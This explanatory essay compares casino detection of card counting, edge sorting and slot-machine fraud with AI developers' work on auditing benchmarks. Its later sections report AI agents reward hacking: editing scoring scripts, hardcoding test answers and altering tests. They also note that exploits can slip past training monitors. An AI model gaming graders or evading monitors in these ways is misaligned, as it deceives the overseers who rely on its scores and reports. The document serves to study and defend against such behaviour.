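Winnings are also better evidence here. A player who used the hidden card perfectly would have a 10% edge and would stand out after 529 hands, or a little over five hours of play.

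Surveillance staff also look for how the information reaches the player. Hannum and Cabot retell a case in which two people sat at opposite ends of a blackjack table. One slouched low enough to glimpse the dealer's hidden card, read it correctly 74% of the time, and signalled to the other by touching red chips for "stand" and green chips for "hit". The dealer turned out to be careless, not an accomplice. An observer who considered only what the second player could see would not have been able to explain that player's decisions.

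### Linking visits and players

A single visit seldom includes enough hands to judge a player, so casinos need to link their visits. They already record how much regular customers bet and for how long, to decide who gets free rooms and meals. The same records let staff add up results over months and find the right video to review.

Pooling also reveals losses that are too small to notice in any one month. Hannum and Cabot describe a slot operator who checked each machine monthly against the limits of normal variation. Dishonest employees learned how much they could steal without crossing those limits. Hannum and Cabot argue that quarterly and annual checks, or a check on all the machines together, would have exposed the theft. If thieves take 1.5 standard errors of a machine's monthly win every month, the loss after a year is 5.2 standard errors of its annual win.

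Casinos can detect teams by looking for connections between players that don't appear in individual records. For example, some teams of slot players wait for a jackpot that grows with every losing bet, then start playing once it is large enough to give them an edge. They need to occupy every machine linked to that jackpot, because otherwise a stranger might win it. This makes the group conspicuous, even though each member looks like an ordinary slot player.

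Casinos have also shared information about suspects. Griffin Investigations, a detective agency, supplied them with the "Griffin book", a file on people it believed were cheats or advantage players. Such a file can save a casino the hundreds of hours it would need to identify a card counter from results alone. But the casino is then relying on the judgement of whoever made the entry, and there seem to be no public figures on how often entries are wrong.

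### The 2014 slot-machine ring

Unusual payouts, video and links between players all played a part in a case that began in Missouri. In June 2014, the Lumiere Place casino in St. Louis noticed that several of its Aristocrat Mark VI slot machines, an older model, had paid out far more than expected. Riverfront Times' *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines* (2017) takes this account from a *Wired* investigation, but adds a different version from Richard Callahan, the federal prosecutor for the area. Callahan said a highway patrol corporal working for the state's gaming commission found the discrepancies and then alerted the casinos.

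Security staff reviewed video from the days with high payouts. It showed a man holding his phone close to a slot machine's screen as he played. He walked away after a few minutes, and later came back and turned stakes of $20 to $60 into as much as $1,300 before moving to another machine. In two days he won just over $21,000. He also let his finger hover over the button for long stretches before suddenly pressing it, which slot players don't normally do.

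Ron Flores, the surveillance chief at the Pechanga casino in California, noticed a similar case in July, when a player kept winning with one hand inside a bag. According to NPR, video of the group's casino visits showed no sign that anyone had physically tampered with a machine. Flores suspected that something in the bag was predicting the results and called the state's justice department. Fountain reports in *Russian Gang Helps Casino Owners Discover Slot Machine Flaw* that the authorities arrested the man, who was Russian.

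According to the press accounts, players sent video of the machines to colleagues in St Petersburg, who had worked out how the machines' random number generator behaved. The colleagues then sent timing signals to the players' phones.

The man from the Lumiere video returned to St. Louis in December with three others. Security staff at the Hollywood Casino spotted them, and the police arrested all four. *Four Russian Nationals Indicted On Fraud Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Missouri, accuses them of conspiring to cheat at least ten casinos in Missouri, Illinois and California. The FBI investigated the case with help from Homeland Security Investigations and agencies in those states. Three pleaded guilty and received two-year prison sentences. The court dismissed the case against the fourth. Callahan said there was no proof that this man had physically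 taken part, while *Wired* reported that he had cooperated with the authorities.

The total is uncertain. Suhr (2014) reported for the Associated Press that prosecutors asked to seize more than $75,000 in cash, and quoted Callahan as putting the winnings in six figures and possibly seven. Investigators later estimated that one trip could bring in around $100,000 and that the group had made 15 to 20 trips, which would total $1.5 million to $2 million. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor the *Riverfront Times* includes a reply from Aristocrat.

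Payouts are usually a poor way to detect advantage players, but they worked here, probably because the players' edge was enormous. On the 8,000-outcome slot machine, a leak of one percentage point takes four million spins to detect. An edge of 100%, which means the player wins one bet per spin on average, would be detectable after about 400. From the payouts, the casino could tell only which machines to check. It needed video to find the player, and his odd pauses suggested how he was winning.

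On 8 May 2016, a day after receiving a report, police in Singapore arrested six people suspected of using electronic devices to cheat at slot machines in the city's two casinos (Singapore Police Force, 2016). Officers seized 16 phones, a laptop, cash and other items worth more than $125,000. Prince, in *Russian slot hackers focusing on new targets*, reports that a security consultant speaking to US regulators at a conference held by GLI, the testing laboratory, linked these arrests to the same organisation. The consultant thought the group might have 40 to 70 members and said it had most recently struck in Peru.

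The claims about the wider organisation are harder to check than the convictions. A later *Wired* article, drawing on someone who said he ran the operation, reported that a team of four could make more than $250,000 a week. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) wrote in *Hacking Slot Machines by Reverse-Engineering the Random Number Generators* that he had "no idea how much of it is true". He was mostly concerned with how easily the machines' makers could have prevented the scheme. The US Justice Department told NPR in 2017 that it knew of no similar American cases since the arrests.

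### Mistaken suspicion and its cost

Casinos often accuse people of counting cards on much weaker evidence. At one of his seminars, Zender asked casino staff whether they had stopped anyone from playing blackjack for counting in the past year. Nearly all had. Only a few used detection software, only a couple had a colleague who could count cards well, and a few more charted bets. Zender estimated that about half the participants used none of these three methods. At another talk, surveillance staff told him that they looked at whether a player was winning and whether the bets varied, but a great many lucky customers also win and vary their bets.

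A bad test can also produce results that seem to confirm it. When Zender worked at Bally's in Las Vegas in the 1980s, the managers had dealers shuffle halfway through the shoe whenever someone betting heavily was winning. This makes counting less profitable, so a counter would leave. The managers took each departure as proof that they had driven off a counter, but it was very weak evidence, because an ordinary customer might well leave too, annoyed at the suspicion.

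A casino loses money when it turns away a player who would have lost. Zender and Uyal estimate that a professional counter wins about 1% of the money wagered, while a typical amateur who has read one book on counting loses 1% to 1.5%. If each bets an average of $100 on 100 hands an hour, the professional costs the casino about $100 an hour and the amateur brings in at least that much. A casino that cares only about this money should therefore stop a suspect from playing only when it thinks the suspect is more likely than not a professional. Zender and Uyal also estimate that people who know how to count but lack the money or the nerve to bet enough lose about 0.5%. If the suspect is either one of these players or a professional, the break-even chance that the suspect is a professional falls to one in three.

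Zender sells training and advice to casinos, so he has an interest in persuading them that their staff can't identify counters. Hannum and Cabot cite experts who see a much larger threat from advantage play as a whole and believe advantage players take as much as 3% of all the money wagered in commercial casinos. That seems implausibly high, since it is more than half of the house edge at double-zero roulette, a game that is hard to beat by skill.

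Casinos can be wrong about the law as well as the facts. Security staff at the Imperial Palace, a Las Vegas casino, detained and handcuffed James Grosjean, a professional advantage player who wrote the 2000 book *Beyond Counting*. In 2004 he won a jury verdict of $400,000 against the casino, but appeals and a Nevada statute left the final amount in doubt. He also won verdicts, including punitive damages, against Caesars Palace and Griffin Investigations. Griffin filed for bankruptcy protection in September 2005 and cited the lawsuit.

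These cases could have gone wrong even if the casinos judged Grosjean's skill correctly. A Nevada casino may generally refuse to let a skilled player continue, but it may not detain someone for skill alone. Shared files make it more dangerous to confuse skill with cheating, because a casino that receives a name may treat a lawful player as a cheat without having watched them play.

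## How do casinos close a flaw once it is known?

A casino that learns of a flaw can change its equipment, its procedures or its rules, or it can act against the player.

Nevada tried to outlaw "handle-popping", a way of pulling a slot machine's handle that made the reels stop early, but newer machines ended it by making the technique obsolete. Kneitel (2019), in *Casino Countermeasures*, recounts that the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that handle-popping wasn't cheating, partly because no rule told players how to pull a handle. Within a month the legislature banned "varying the pull of the handle" to affect the outcome, but in 1991 the court refused to apply the ban, partly because nobody had defined a normal pull.

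A small change of procedure can be enough to close a flaw. The pattern on the back of a playing card is often cut unevenly, so its two long edges look slightly different. In "edge sorting", a player gets the valuable cards turned one way and the rest the other, and can then recognise them face down. *One, Two, Sort the Shoe; Three, Four, Win Some More* (Carr, 2021) mentions a casino that had a remedy before June 2012. Its dealers turned the blackjack cards before shuffling, and a supervisor explained that this stopped anyone from identifying them by their backs.

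After the mathematician Edward Thorp beat two baccarat side bets in 1963, the Dunes and the Sands casinos removed the bets, according to UC Irvine Libraries' *a winning hand*, an exhibit based on Thorp's papers.

Casinos have also excluded players and sued them. Resorts International in Atlantic City excluded the card counter Kenneth Uston in 1979. The nearby Borgata sued the poker player Phil Ivey in 2014 over nearly $10 million he had won by edge sorting.

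### Blackjack after 1962

Thorp's 1962 book *Beat the Dealer* taught the public to count cards at blackjack. Casinos could already defeat counting completely by shuffling after every hand, which kept the count from building up. But Time's *Beating the Dealer* reported in January 1963 that casinos did this only as a last resort, because it slowed the game and reduced their profits.

On 1 April 1964 the Nevada Resort Hotel Association announced new blackjack rules. Dealers would reshuffle after a couple of deals, and the rules restricted when players could split a pair into two hands or double down, which means doubling the bet and taking one more card. Both options let players bet more when the cards favour them, so the restrictions raised the house edge for everyone.

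Thorp had predicted that ordinary customers would hate the changes. They stopped playing, and the casinos had to bring back the old rules. A rule that doubles the house edge still earns a casino less if it drives away more than half of the betting.

Casinos also added decks to blackjack. A single deck was standard in Nevada until the early 1960s, when casinos began dealing four or six from a shoe. Thorp thought this made counting only slightly harder for anyone using the High-Low system. But the extra decks also reduced the effect of each card. Removing one 5 from six decks helps the player only about a sixth as much as removing one from a single deck, so the odds swing in the player's favour less often and less far.

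Other casinos shuffled early only when the remaining cards favoured the player, which is called preferential shuffling. A card counter soon leaves such a game, but an ordinary customer usually stays and plays mostly when the remaining cards are unfavourable. Kneitel cites estimates that this adds about 1.5 percentage points to the house edge.

Zender estimated that shuffling on every favourable count gains the casino only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, and thought the lost playing time would cost more than that. The estimates may differ because the player's advantage swings further with a single deck than with a shoe. If customers normally lose 1% of what they bet, a gain of 0.3 points is worthwhile only if the table loses less than 23% of its hands to shuffling, while for a gain of 1.5 points the limit is 60%.

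Preferential shuffling is also legally doubtful. Critics compare it to removing aces and tens from the deck, which would be illegal. Kneitel reports that a former chairman of the Nevada Gaming Control Board thought it was probably illegal, although the board had no written policy on it. The mathematician Peter Griffin thought the practice merely mirrored what card counters do.

A continuous shuffling machine protects a game against card counting without slowing it down. After each round, the dealer puts the used cards back into the machine, which mixes them with the rest. The next round comes from a nearly complete set of cards, so counting gives players very little information, and the dealer never has to stop and shuffle. Some machines mix the returned cards too slowly, which can let players track them.

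Casinos may still have to give customers a reason to play at a table with a continuous shuffler. In 2002, The Vindicator's *The parlay card* described a downtown Las Vegas casino that dealt blackjack from an eight-deck continuous shuffler and advertised the "world's most liberal" rules. Players could double down on two, three or four cards and won automatically with any six cards totalling 21 or less.

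The most profitable change was probably a lower payout for a blackjack, which is an ace with a ten or face card. The traditional payout is 3 to 2, or $15 on a $10 bet. In July 2003, Eng (2003) reported that 24 Las Vegas casinos were paying only 6 to 5, or $12, mainly at single-deck tables.

This small change costs players a lot. With one deck, a player gets a blackjack on 4.83% of hands, and in 3.67% of those cases the dealer has one too and nobody wins. That leaves a winning blackjack on 4.65% of hands. The new payout takes away 0.3 of a bet each time, so the house edge rises by

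0.0465 × 0.3 = 0.0140, or 1.4 percentage points.

A counter with a 1% edge would now lose about 0.4% on average, so the casino could offer a single deck again with little to fear from counters. LA Weekly described casinos bringing back single-deck games under names such as "Super Fun 21".

The table compares some of these measures in a simple example. Each hand takes 30 seconds, and so does a manual shuffle. An ordinary customer bets $10 a hand and loses 1% under the normal rules, while a counter has an edge of 1%.

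| Measure | Hands an hour | Casino's hourly win from an ordinary customer | Counter's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every five hands | 100 | $10 | 1% |
| Shuffle after every hand | 60 | $6 | None |
| Continuous shuffler | 120 | $12 | Almost none |
| Shuffle every five hands, pay 6 to 5 | 100 | $24 | −0.4% |

With the lower payout, the casino in this example could lose more than half of its customers' play and still come out ahead. According to Easy Vegas, a hobbyist's website, the payout first appeared at the Flamingo in 2003. By 2014 it had spread to the Venetian and the Palazzo, two large casinos. Kiersz criticised their rule change in *Two Casinos Just Made A Tiny Rule That Massively Hurts Blackjack Players*.

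Customers may have put up with this because it is harder to notice than the 1964 rules. A player gets a blackjack only about once in 21 hands and still receives a bonus for it, whereas those rules took away choices players were used to making. Casinos may have lost some business. According to Easy Vegas, the Las Vegas Strip lost 78 blackjack tables between 2000 and 2007, but much else could have caused that.

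### Why some known flaws stay open

Casinos could make card counting worthless, yet many still deal games that a good counter can beat. Kneitel reports that some casinos think card counters do too little harm to justify the cost of stopping them. I. Nelson Rose, a law professor who has testified for players, doubts that counters have ever bankrupted a well-run casino.

A beatable game can be good for business, because it attracts people who wrongly think they can beat it. Carr quotes an industry newsletter publisher who guessed that for every good card counter, there are ten people who only think they are good. By Zender and Uyal's figures, a casino would make a net gain of at least $900 an hour from one professional and ten typical amateur counters, all betting an average of $100 a hand, so a fix that drove all eleven away would lose it money.

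Replacing equipment can also cost more than the flaw does. In its 2017 investigation of the slot-machine ring, *Wired* reported that most casinos couldn't afford the newest machines, which use encryption to protect their random number generators, and that it made financial sense to keep the old ones and accept an occasional loss as long as customers still liked them. This is a magazine's account of the industry's reasoning, but it is plausible. If a casino had 40 vulnerable machines and each replacement cost $20,000, replacing them all would cost $800,000, about as much as the casino would lose in 38 visits like the one in which a member of the ring won $21,000 at Lumiere Place.

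Neither explanation fits edge sorting very well, since turning some of the cards before a shuffle takes only a few seconds. The flaw was common, and at least some casinos knew about it. Eliot Jacobson, a mathematician who advises casinos, found that more than two thirds of the 50 casino decks he owned could be edge-sorted. In 2011 Cheung Yin Sun, a professional gambler, used edge sorting to win $1.1 million in 40 minutes at the Aria in Las Vegas, and the casino's security staff took two days to work out how. The head of surveillance at MGM Resorts, which owns the Aria, didn't consider edge sorting cheating but called such losses "preventable".

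The next year Sun used the same method with Ivey at the Borgata, then half owned by MGM. The Borgata said it hadn't known about the technique. Carr finds this hard to believe, because surveillance newsletters had already described Sun's play. Either way, the casino had a reason not to ask many questions, since it wanted a famous customer who bet up to $100,000 a hand.

### Excluding card counters

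*Dealing With Card-Counters* (Rose, 2002) reports that Nevada casinos may exclude people for counting cards or even just for winning, as long as they don't discriminate on grounds such as race or religion.

In New Jersey, by contrast, the Casino Control Commission restricted reshuffling on 5 January 1979, which greatly improved a card counter's odds. By the end of the month, Resorts had excluded Uston. The casino admitted that the commission could nearly eliminate the advantage of counting by changing the rules, but this would slow the game and cut the casino's profits. Excluding counters would protect the casino without slowing the game for everyone else.

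In *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc.* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled that the casino could not exclude Uston for counting cards. He had followed all the rules of blackjack. Because the state's Casino Control Commission controlled those rules, down to the dealer's tone of voice, only the commission could exclude people for how they played. The court did not decide whether the commission could lawfully ban card counters, but it warned that a ban might weaken public confidence in the games, especially if casinos excluded other people by mistake.

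New Jersey casinos then regained through regulation some of what they had lost in court. The commission let them shuffle after any round and lower the betting limit for a player they identified as a counter. Most of a counter's advantage comes from betting more at the right moments, so a low enough limit has much the same effect as exclusion. An Australian casino went further and made one player bet exactly 25 Australian dollars on every hand. But Rose reports that a New Zealand court prohibited a casino from using continuous shufflers or any other countermeasure against a card counter. Rose worked for the player in that case, which was still going on when he wrote.

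### Edge sorting in court

Ivey and Sun played baccarat, and a version of it called punto banco, in which players bet on which of two hands will finish closer to nine. Players make no decisions after betting, so the result is normally pure chance, with a house edge of a little over 1%. Knowing whether the first card is high helps a player greatly, because that card always goes to the same hand.

At Crockfords, a London casino, in August 2012, the pair got this information in four steps:

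1. As the dealer revealed each card, Sun pretended to be superstitious and called it "good" or "not good". The dealer turned the good cards one way and the others the opposite way.
2. Ivey said that he had won with these cards and asked to keep them for the next round of play.
3. A machine shuffled the cards without rotating any of them, so they kept their orientation.
4. Before each new bet, the visible edge of the next card showed whether it was good.

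This gives the player an edge of about 6.5% if played perfectly. Ivey won £7.7 million in two days. Nine days later Crockfords refused to pay, and he sued.

Ivey lost at every stage. The UK Supreme Court, in *Ivey (Appellant) v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords (Respondent)* (2017), declined to define cheating exactly, but said that it normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is objectively improper under the rules of the game. Punto banco is meant to be a game of pure chance, and Ivey had taken "positive steps to fix the deck". Rearranging the cards himself would plainly have been cheating, and he had achieved the same result by tricking the dealer into thinking that what she did was irrelevant.

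The courts accepted that Ivey sincerely believed he wasn't cheating, but the Supreme Court held that this made no difference, because cheating doesn't require dishonesty as a separate element. It added that his conduct would have been dishonest by ordinary people's standards anyway. The trial judge had distinguished Ivey's play from taking advantage of a mistake the player isn't responsible for, so someone who noticed the uneven backs but never asked for a card to be turned might have had a better case. In the terms used earlier, the court treated the scheme as tampering, even though neither player touched a card.

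The American case involved the same method but was decided under different law. Ivey and Sun visited the Borgata four times between April and October 2012. Ivey asked for a private playing area, a dealer who spoke Mandarin, a seat for Sun, a particular brand of purple cards for the whole session, and an automatic shuffler. The Borgata agreed to all five requests. He won $9,626,000. On the July visit his average bet was $89,000, so edge sorting turned the casino's expected profit of about $1,000 a hand into an expected loss of about $6,000. During Ivey's last visit, the Borgata learned of the scheme from a news report about Crockfords. It had already paid him, so in this case the casino had to sue.

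In *Marina District Development Co., LLC v. Ivey et al*, a federal court in New Jersey held in October 2016 that Ivey and Sun had broken no rule of baccarat and committed no fraud. The Borgata could have refused their requests, and they had no duty to explain them. But gambling in New Jersey is lawful only under the state's Casino Control Act, which forbids the use of marked cards. The judge decided that having a dealer turn cards to reveal their value counts as marking them. Ivey and Sun had therefore breached their contract with the casino and had to return their winnings.

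The players argued that edge sorting was no different from card counting. The judge answered that a counter uses "memory and statistics, not a manipulation of the cards". Both courts thus distinguished changing the state of the game from observing it, but they disagreed about how much the deception mattered. In London, tricking the dealer was central to the finding of cheating. The New Jersey judge thought the talk of superstition immaterial and faulted the players only for using cards they had caused to be marked.

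The American ruling is also less secure. During the appeal, one judge told the Borgata that "nothing was hidden from you". The appeals court sent the parties to mediation, and they settled on confidential terms in July 2020, so the court never decided whether edge sorting counts as marking cards. The state had declined to bring criminal charges. The Borgata could recover only $27, the price of the uneven cards, from the company that made them.

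### Did the fixes move players to other flaws?

Nobody seems to have tracked advantage players over time, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Thorp's case is ambiguous. Casinos barred him from blackjack, and he won at baccarat, but he might have moved to baccarat anyway, since he had already worked out blackjack and baccarat was a natural next problem for a mathematician. He also kept exploiting the flaw in blackjack. After shaving off his beard and changing his clothes, he played without trouble in casinos that had barred him the day before.

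Casinos' efforts to spot card counters probably encouraged some players to change their methods. In May 1977 five people kept winning large amounts at blackjack in Lake Tahoe. According to *High-Tech Casino Advantage Play* (Schnell-Davis, 2012), they neither played like card counters nor visibly signalled to each other. They were using hidden computers, which also relied on the cards already dealt, so they were exploiting the same flaw in a new way. Nevada later banned such devices, and in 1987 its Supreme Court upheld the ban in the case of a man who had built a computer into his shoes that he could operate with his toes.

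Shuffling machines are the best evidence that a fix for one flaw can make another easier to exploit. Las Vegas casinos introduced them in 1992 in response to card counting. Twenty years later, Ivey asked for one because it would keep the cards facing the way Sun had arranged them. The Borgata said that a dealer shuffling by hand would have turned part of the deck and ruined the scheme. But Jacobson says players had used edge sorting for at least 50 years, so the machines didn't create it. Sun took it up after three weeks in jail over an unpaid $100,000 debt to an MGM casino because she wanted to win the money back, not because of a fix to blackjack.

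Removing the players without fixing the flaw may only send them elsewhere. Members of the slot-machine ring were arrested in the United States in 2014, and a security consultant linked later incidents in Singapore and Peru to the same organisation.

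## How do AI developers audit, monitor and repair environments?

Designers of AI benchmarks have mostly repaired flaws one at a time, after an agent had exploited them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe the usual routine, in which someone reports an exploit, the organisers remove the offending result and patch that one grader, and the same kind of exploit turns up in another task. In 2026 several research groups built tools to check environments for flaws before agents are trained or scored on them.

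### Searching a benchmark for flaws

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes, such as answers left within the agent's reach. They turned these into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers. Someone has to work through the list again for every new benchmark and every revision, so they also built BenchJack, a program that has a coding agent do the audit. It works in three stages:

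1. It sets up the benchmark and maps how the scoring works, noting each point where the grader relies on something the agent controls.
2. It searches for the eight classes of flaw and records the location and severity of each one it finds.
3. It tries to build an exploit that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks.

The exploit proves that the flaw is real, and it is easier to check than a list of suspected flaws because anyone can see that a program which did no work got a high score. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official scoring program and use only the information and actions that a model would have in a normal run.

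Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing, and desktop and terminal work. It reported 219 flaws and built a working exploit for each benchmark. Nine of the ten exploits got nearly perfect scores. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how vulnerable a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either a single task or all of them. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, fifty flaws that each affect one task expose at most a tenth of the tasks, while one flaw in the shared grader can expose all of them.

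BenchJack can read the grader's code, which agents often can't. As with Lyu and colleagues' LLM judges, its results show which exploits a grader would accept, not which ones a model would try. Attackers who can't see the grader find exploits for far fewer tasks. Zhong and colleagues told three language models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 terminal tasks without showing them the graders, and the models found exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they found exploits for 13 of 89 tasks, while BenchJack's exploit passed nearly all of the 89 tasks in what appears to be the same set.

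Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits almost entirely stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the patched versions for new exploits, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Some of the others run the agent and the grader in the same process, which Wang and colleagues regard as a design choice that a patch can't undo.

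On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit to below 10%, and to zero on two of them. The same coding agent, Claude Code, did both the attacking and the patching, so a different attacker might still succeed.

### Pairing an attacker with a repairer

The method that Zhong and colleagues propose adds a check that the repaired grader still accepts honest work. Each round has three steps:

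1. An attacker model tries to pass the task without doing it.
2. A repairer model edits the grader to block the exploit, unless it decides that the attacker solved the task honestly.
3. A solver model attempts the task honestly under the new grader. If it fails, the program discards the edit and shows the repairer what went wrong.

The rounds continue until the attacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The attacker can read the grader's code, but the agents it stands in for can't. This advantage let a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, build defences against stronger ones. Tasks with the same grading code share repairs. On KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU programs, the final grader for the task Zhong and colleagues examined contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own rounds.

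They tested the repaired graders with exploits that other people had published and with attacks that stronger models devised themselves.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **KernelBench** | | |
| Published exploits that worked (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks that worked | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks that worked | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed | 98% | 98% |
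| **Terminal Bench, 77 tasks** | | |
| Published exploits that worked (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks that worked | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed | 76% | 65% |

Each model made 49 attacks of its own on KernelBench. If all 49 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%.

The KernelBench results in the table also needed a late correction. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver model with a fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard way of submitting GPU code, so it still passed when the repairer blocked that method. As a result, the final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. The team then had the repairer relax two overly broad defences, which restored the honest pass rate and let no attacks through.

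On Terminal Bench they kept the same solver model, but the honest pass rate still fell by 11 percentage points. In one task, the repairer added a check against a reference calculation, but the check also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different statistical method. Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited judges mostly on problems they seldom solved, so a grader that rejects more honest work during training may make policies more likely to use any remaining exploit.

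Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. One such task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but inside the test environment, a securely erased file looks the same as one the agent simply deleted.

### Held-out tests and impossible tasks

Audits will miss some flaws, so developers also check agents' work while an environment is in use. The simplest check is a held-out test. The programming benchmark *EvilGenie* hides 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one may be hardcoded.

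In *EvilGenie*'s trial of three commercial coding agents on 154 problems, 14 submissions fit this description. People who read the code judged that seven were reward hacking and three relied on rules of thumb that happened to suit the visible tests. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow for a large hidden test and one missed an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test, so a designer could reduce false alarms by flagging only submissions that fail at least two, but would then miss some exploits.

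Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three programs by Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test using a rule of thumb that didn't solve the general problem. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Gallego's GPU experiments also suggest that held-out tests work better when they differ from the visible ones in ways that matter. Some agents stored answers for only a few tests and failed even the visible ones, so a check limited to passing submissions would miss those attempts.

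An LLM judge that read the code did better. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the reward hacking that people had confirmed. However, people mainly reviewed cases that some automatic check had flagged, so an exploit that escaped every check wouldn't count as a miss. The test also used short contest problems, which are easy to judge. *EvilGenie* cites evidence that LLM judges do much worse on the larger programs in SWE-bench.

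Designers can avoid the need for judgement by planting something that only a cheating agent would use, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does with its hidden solution files. In a related approach, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing programming problems so that no correct program can pass them, which means that any agent that passes must have cheated.

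This signal is clear, but it may come from an unusual situation. Many of the agents that ImpossibleBench caught had corrected a wrong test, which their instructions forbade but a programmer might welcome elsewhere. Agents may also react differently to different kinds of bad test. On ImpossibleBench's contest problems, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. On the nine *EvilGenie* problems with faulty tests, most of which accept only one of several correct answers, the rates were 44% and 33%. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. *EvilGenie* suggests that a model may be more willing to store an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one it knows is wrong.

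### Locked graders

A designer can also put the grader out of the agent's reach. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. Their agents had to improve a machine-learning program for one of three tasks: judging credit risk, recognising images or classifying the tone of film reviews. In the unprotected version, the agent could edit any file in its folder, including the script that calculated its score. In the locked version, a clean copy of the script outside the folder calculated the score.

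When the grader was unprotected, agents edited the scoring script or changed how it reported the result in half of the episodes, without being told to. Locking the grader reduced successful tampering to zero, which was almost guaranteed because edits to the agent's copy no longer affected the score.

The 50% rate may not generalise to other agents. Atinafu and Cohen used two small, old models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, each in two versions of the agent. The rate was 50% for both models, which could mean that one version edited the scoring script nearly every time and the other almost never. They also counted any edit to the script as an attempt, whatever the reason.

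Locking increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%. The same protections together added only about 2% for a control agent that changed nothing. Most of the slowdown apparently came from agents repeatedly editing and rerunning their programs, which triggered the extra checks each time.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that both edited the grader and read the test answers during training. When only the grader was locked, the attacks still read the answers in all 120 episodes for each model, and when only the answers were blocked, they still edited the grader every time. Both methods failed only when both protections were on.

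Newer benchmarks combine several of these checks. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests agents on physics simulations, keeps the grader's files out of the agent's reach and rebuilds each submission in a clean folder before scoring it. Claude Opus 5 then checks the logs and code of every run for forbidden acts. A run with a violation counts as a failure, however fast and accurate the program is.

### KernelGuard

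KernelGuard protects *KernelBot*, an open platform for competitions in writing fast GPU programs. This is a harder version of the problem, because the platform receives thousands of entries a day from strangers who can read the grader's code, and many of them use coding agents. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues presented the system at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*.

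KernelGuard has three parts. The first is a set of fixed rules, initially written by experts, that check the submitted code for known signs of cheating. The second compares the measured speed with the chip's physical limits, much as other GPU benchmarks do. Baslak and colleagues set these limits conservatively, so that an honest program is unlikely to be flagged even if it is unusually good. The third is an LLM judge that can use software tools to investigate a submission. When the judge is highly confident that it has found an exploit, the finding becomes a new fixed rule.

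This last step saves time. The three competitions in the study received 182,798 submissions in 32 days, or about 5,700 a day. If a model took 30 seconds to investigate each one, it would need about 48 hours to get through a day's entries. A fixed rule can check them almost instantly, and people can read the rule to see why it flagged something. But a wrong rule repeats the judge's mistake on every similar entry. The PyPI page for *KernelGuard*, the rule-based part, describes an audit mode that tests the rules against submissions people have already reviewed, and a stricter setting, meant for review, that catches more exploits.

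Other developers also turn past exploits into rules. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) compares systems that write GPU programs, as they stood in November 2026. One of them, CAKE, adds rules to its checker as failures occur, while another, AKO, relies on people to enforce its rules against cheating.

The share of submissions that were hacked fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before the organisers installed KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. At the old rate, about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacked.

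### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The rate fell by much more than chance would explain if submissions were independent, but hacked submissions probably come in streaks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that once an agent has gamed the grader, its later attempts tend to reuse the same exploit. If each cheating contestant sent in 100 hacked programs, about 49 contestants would account for all 4,889, and the rate could fall sharply just because a few of them left.

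Other things may have changed between the two periods. Contestants may try more exploits early in a competition and settle on their best honest program near the end. Organisers might install a guard just after an unusually bad week, when the rate would probably have fallen anyway. The three competitions may also have differed in how easy they were to exploit.

The comparison also depends on how well the organisers could recognise hacked programs in each period. If contestants switched to exploits that nobody had identified, the measured rate would fall even if they hacked just as often. But if hacking had continued at 3.45%, the organisers would have had to miss nearly nine in ten of the later cases, which seems unlikely unless a new exploit had almost completely replaced the old ones. KernelGuard probably reduced hacking, but the figures don't show by how much.

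A better test would start KernelGuard at a randomly chosen time in each competition. If the rate fell each time it started, other explanations would be much less plausible. Organisers could also have experts review a random sample of the submissions that KernelGuard had cleared. If the experts found no exploits in a sample of 1,000, the true share of exploits among cleared submissions would probably be below 0.3%.

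### Penalising what a monitor catches

Developers can use the same checks to change a model's behaviour. A monitor, which may be a program or another model, reviews what the model did during training and flags suspected exploits. If developers lower the reward for every flagged run, training then favours the exploits that the monitor misses, as METR warned.

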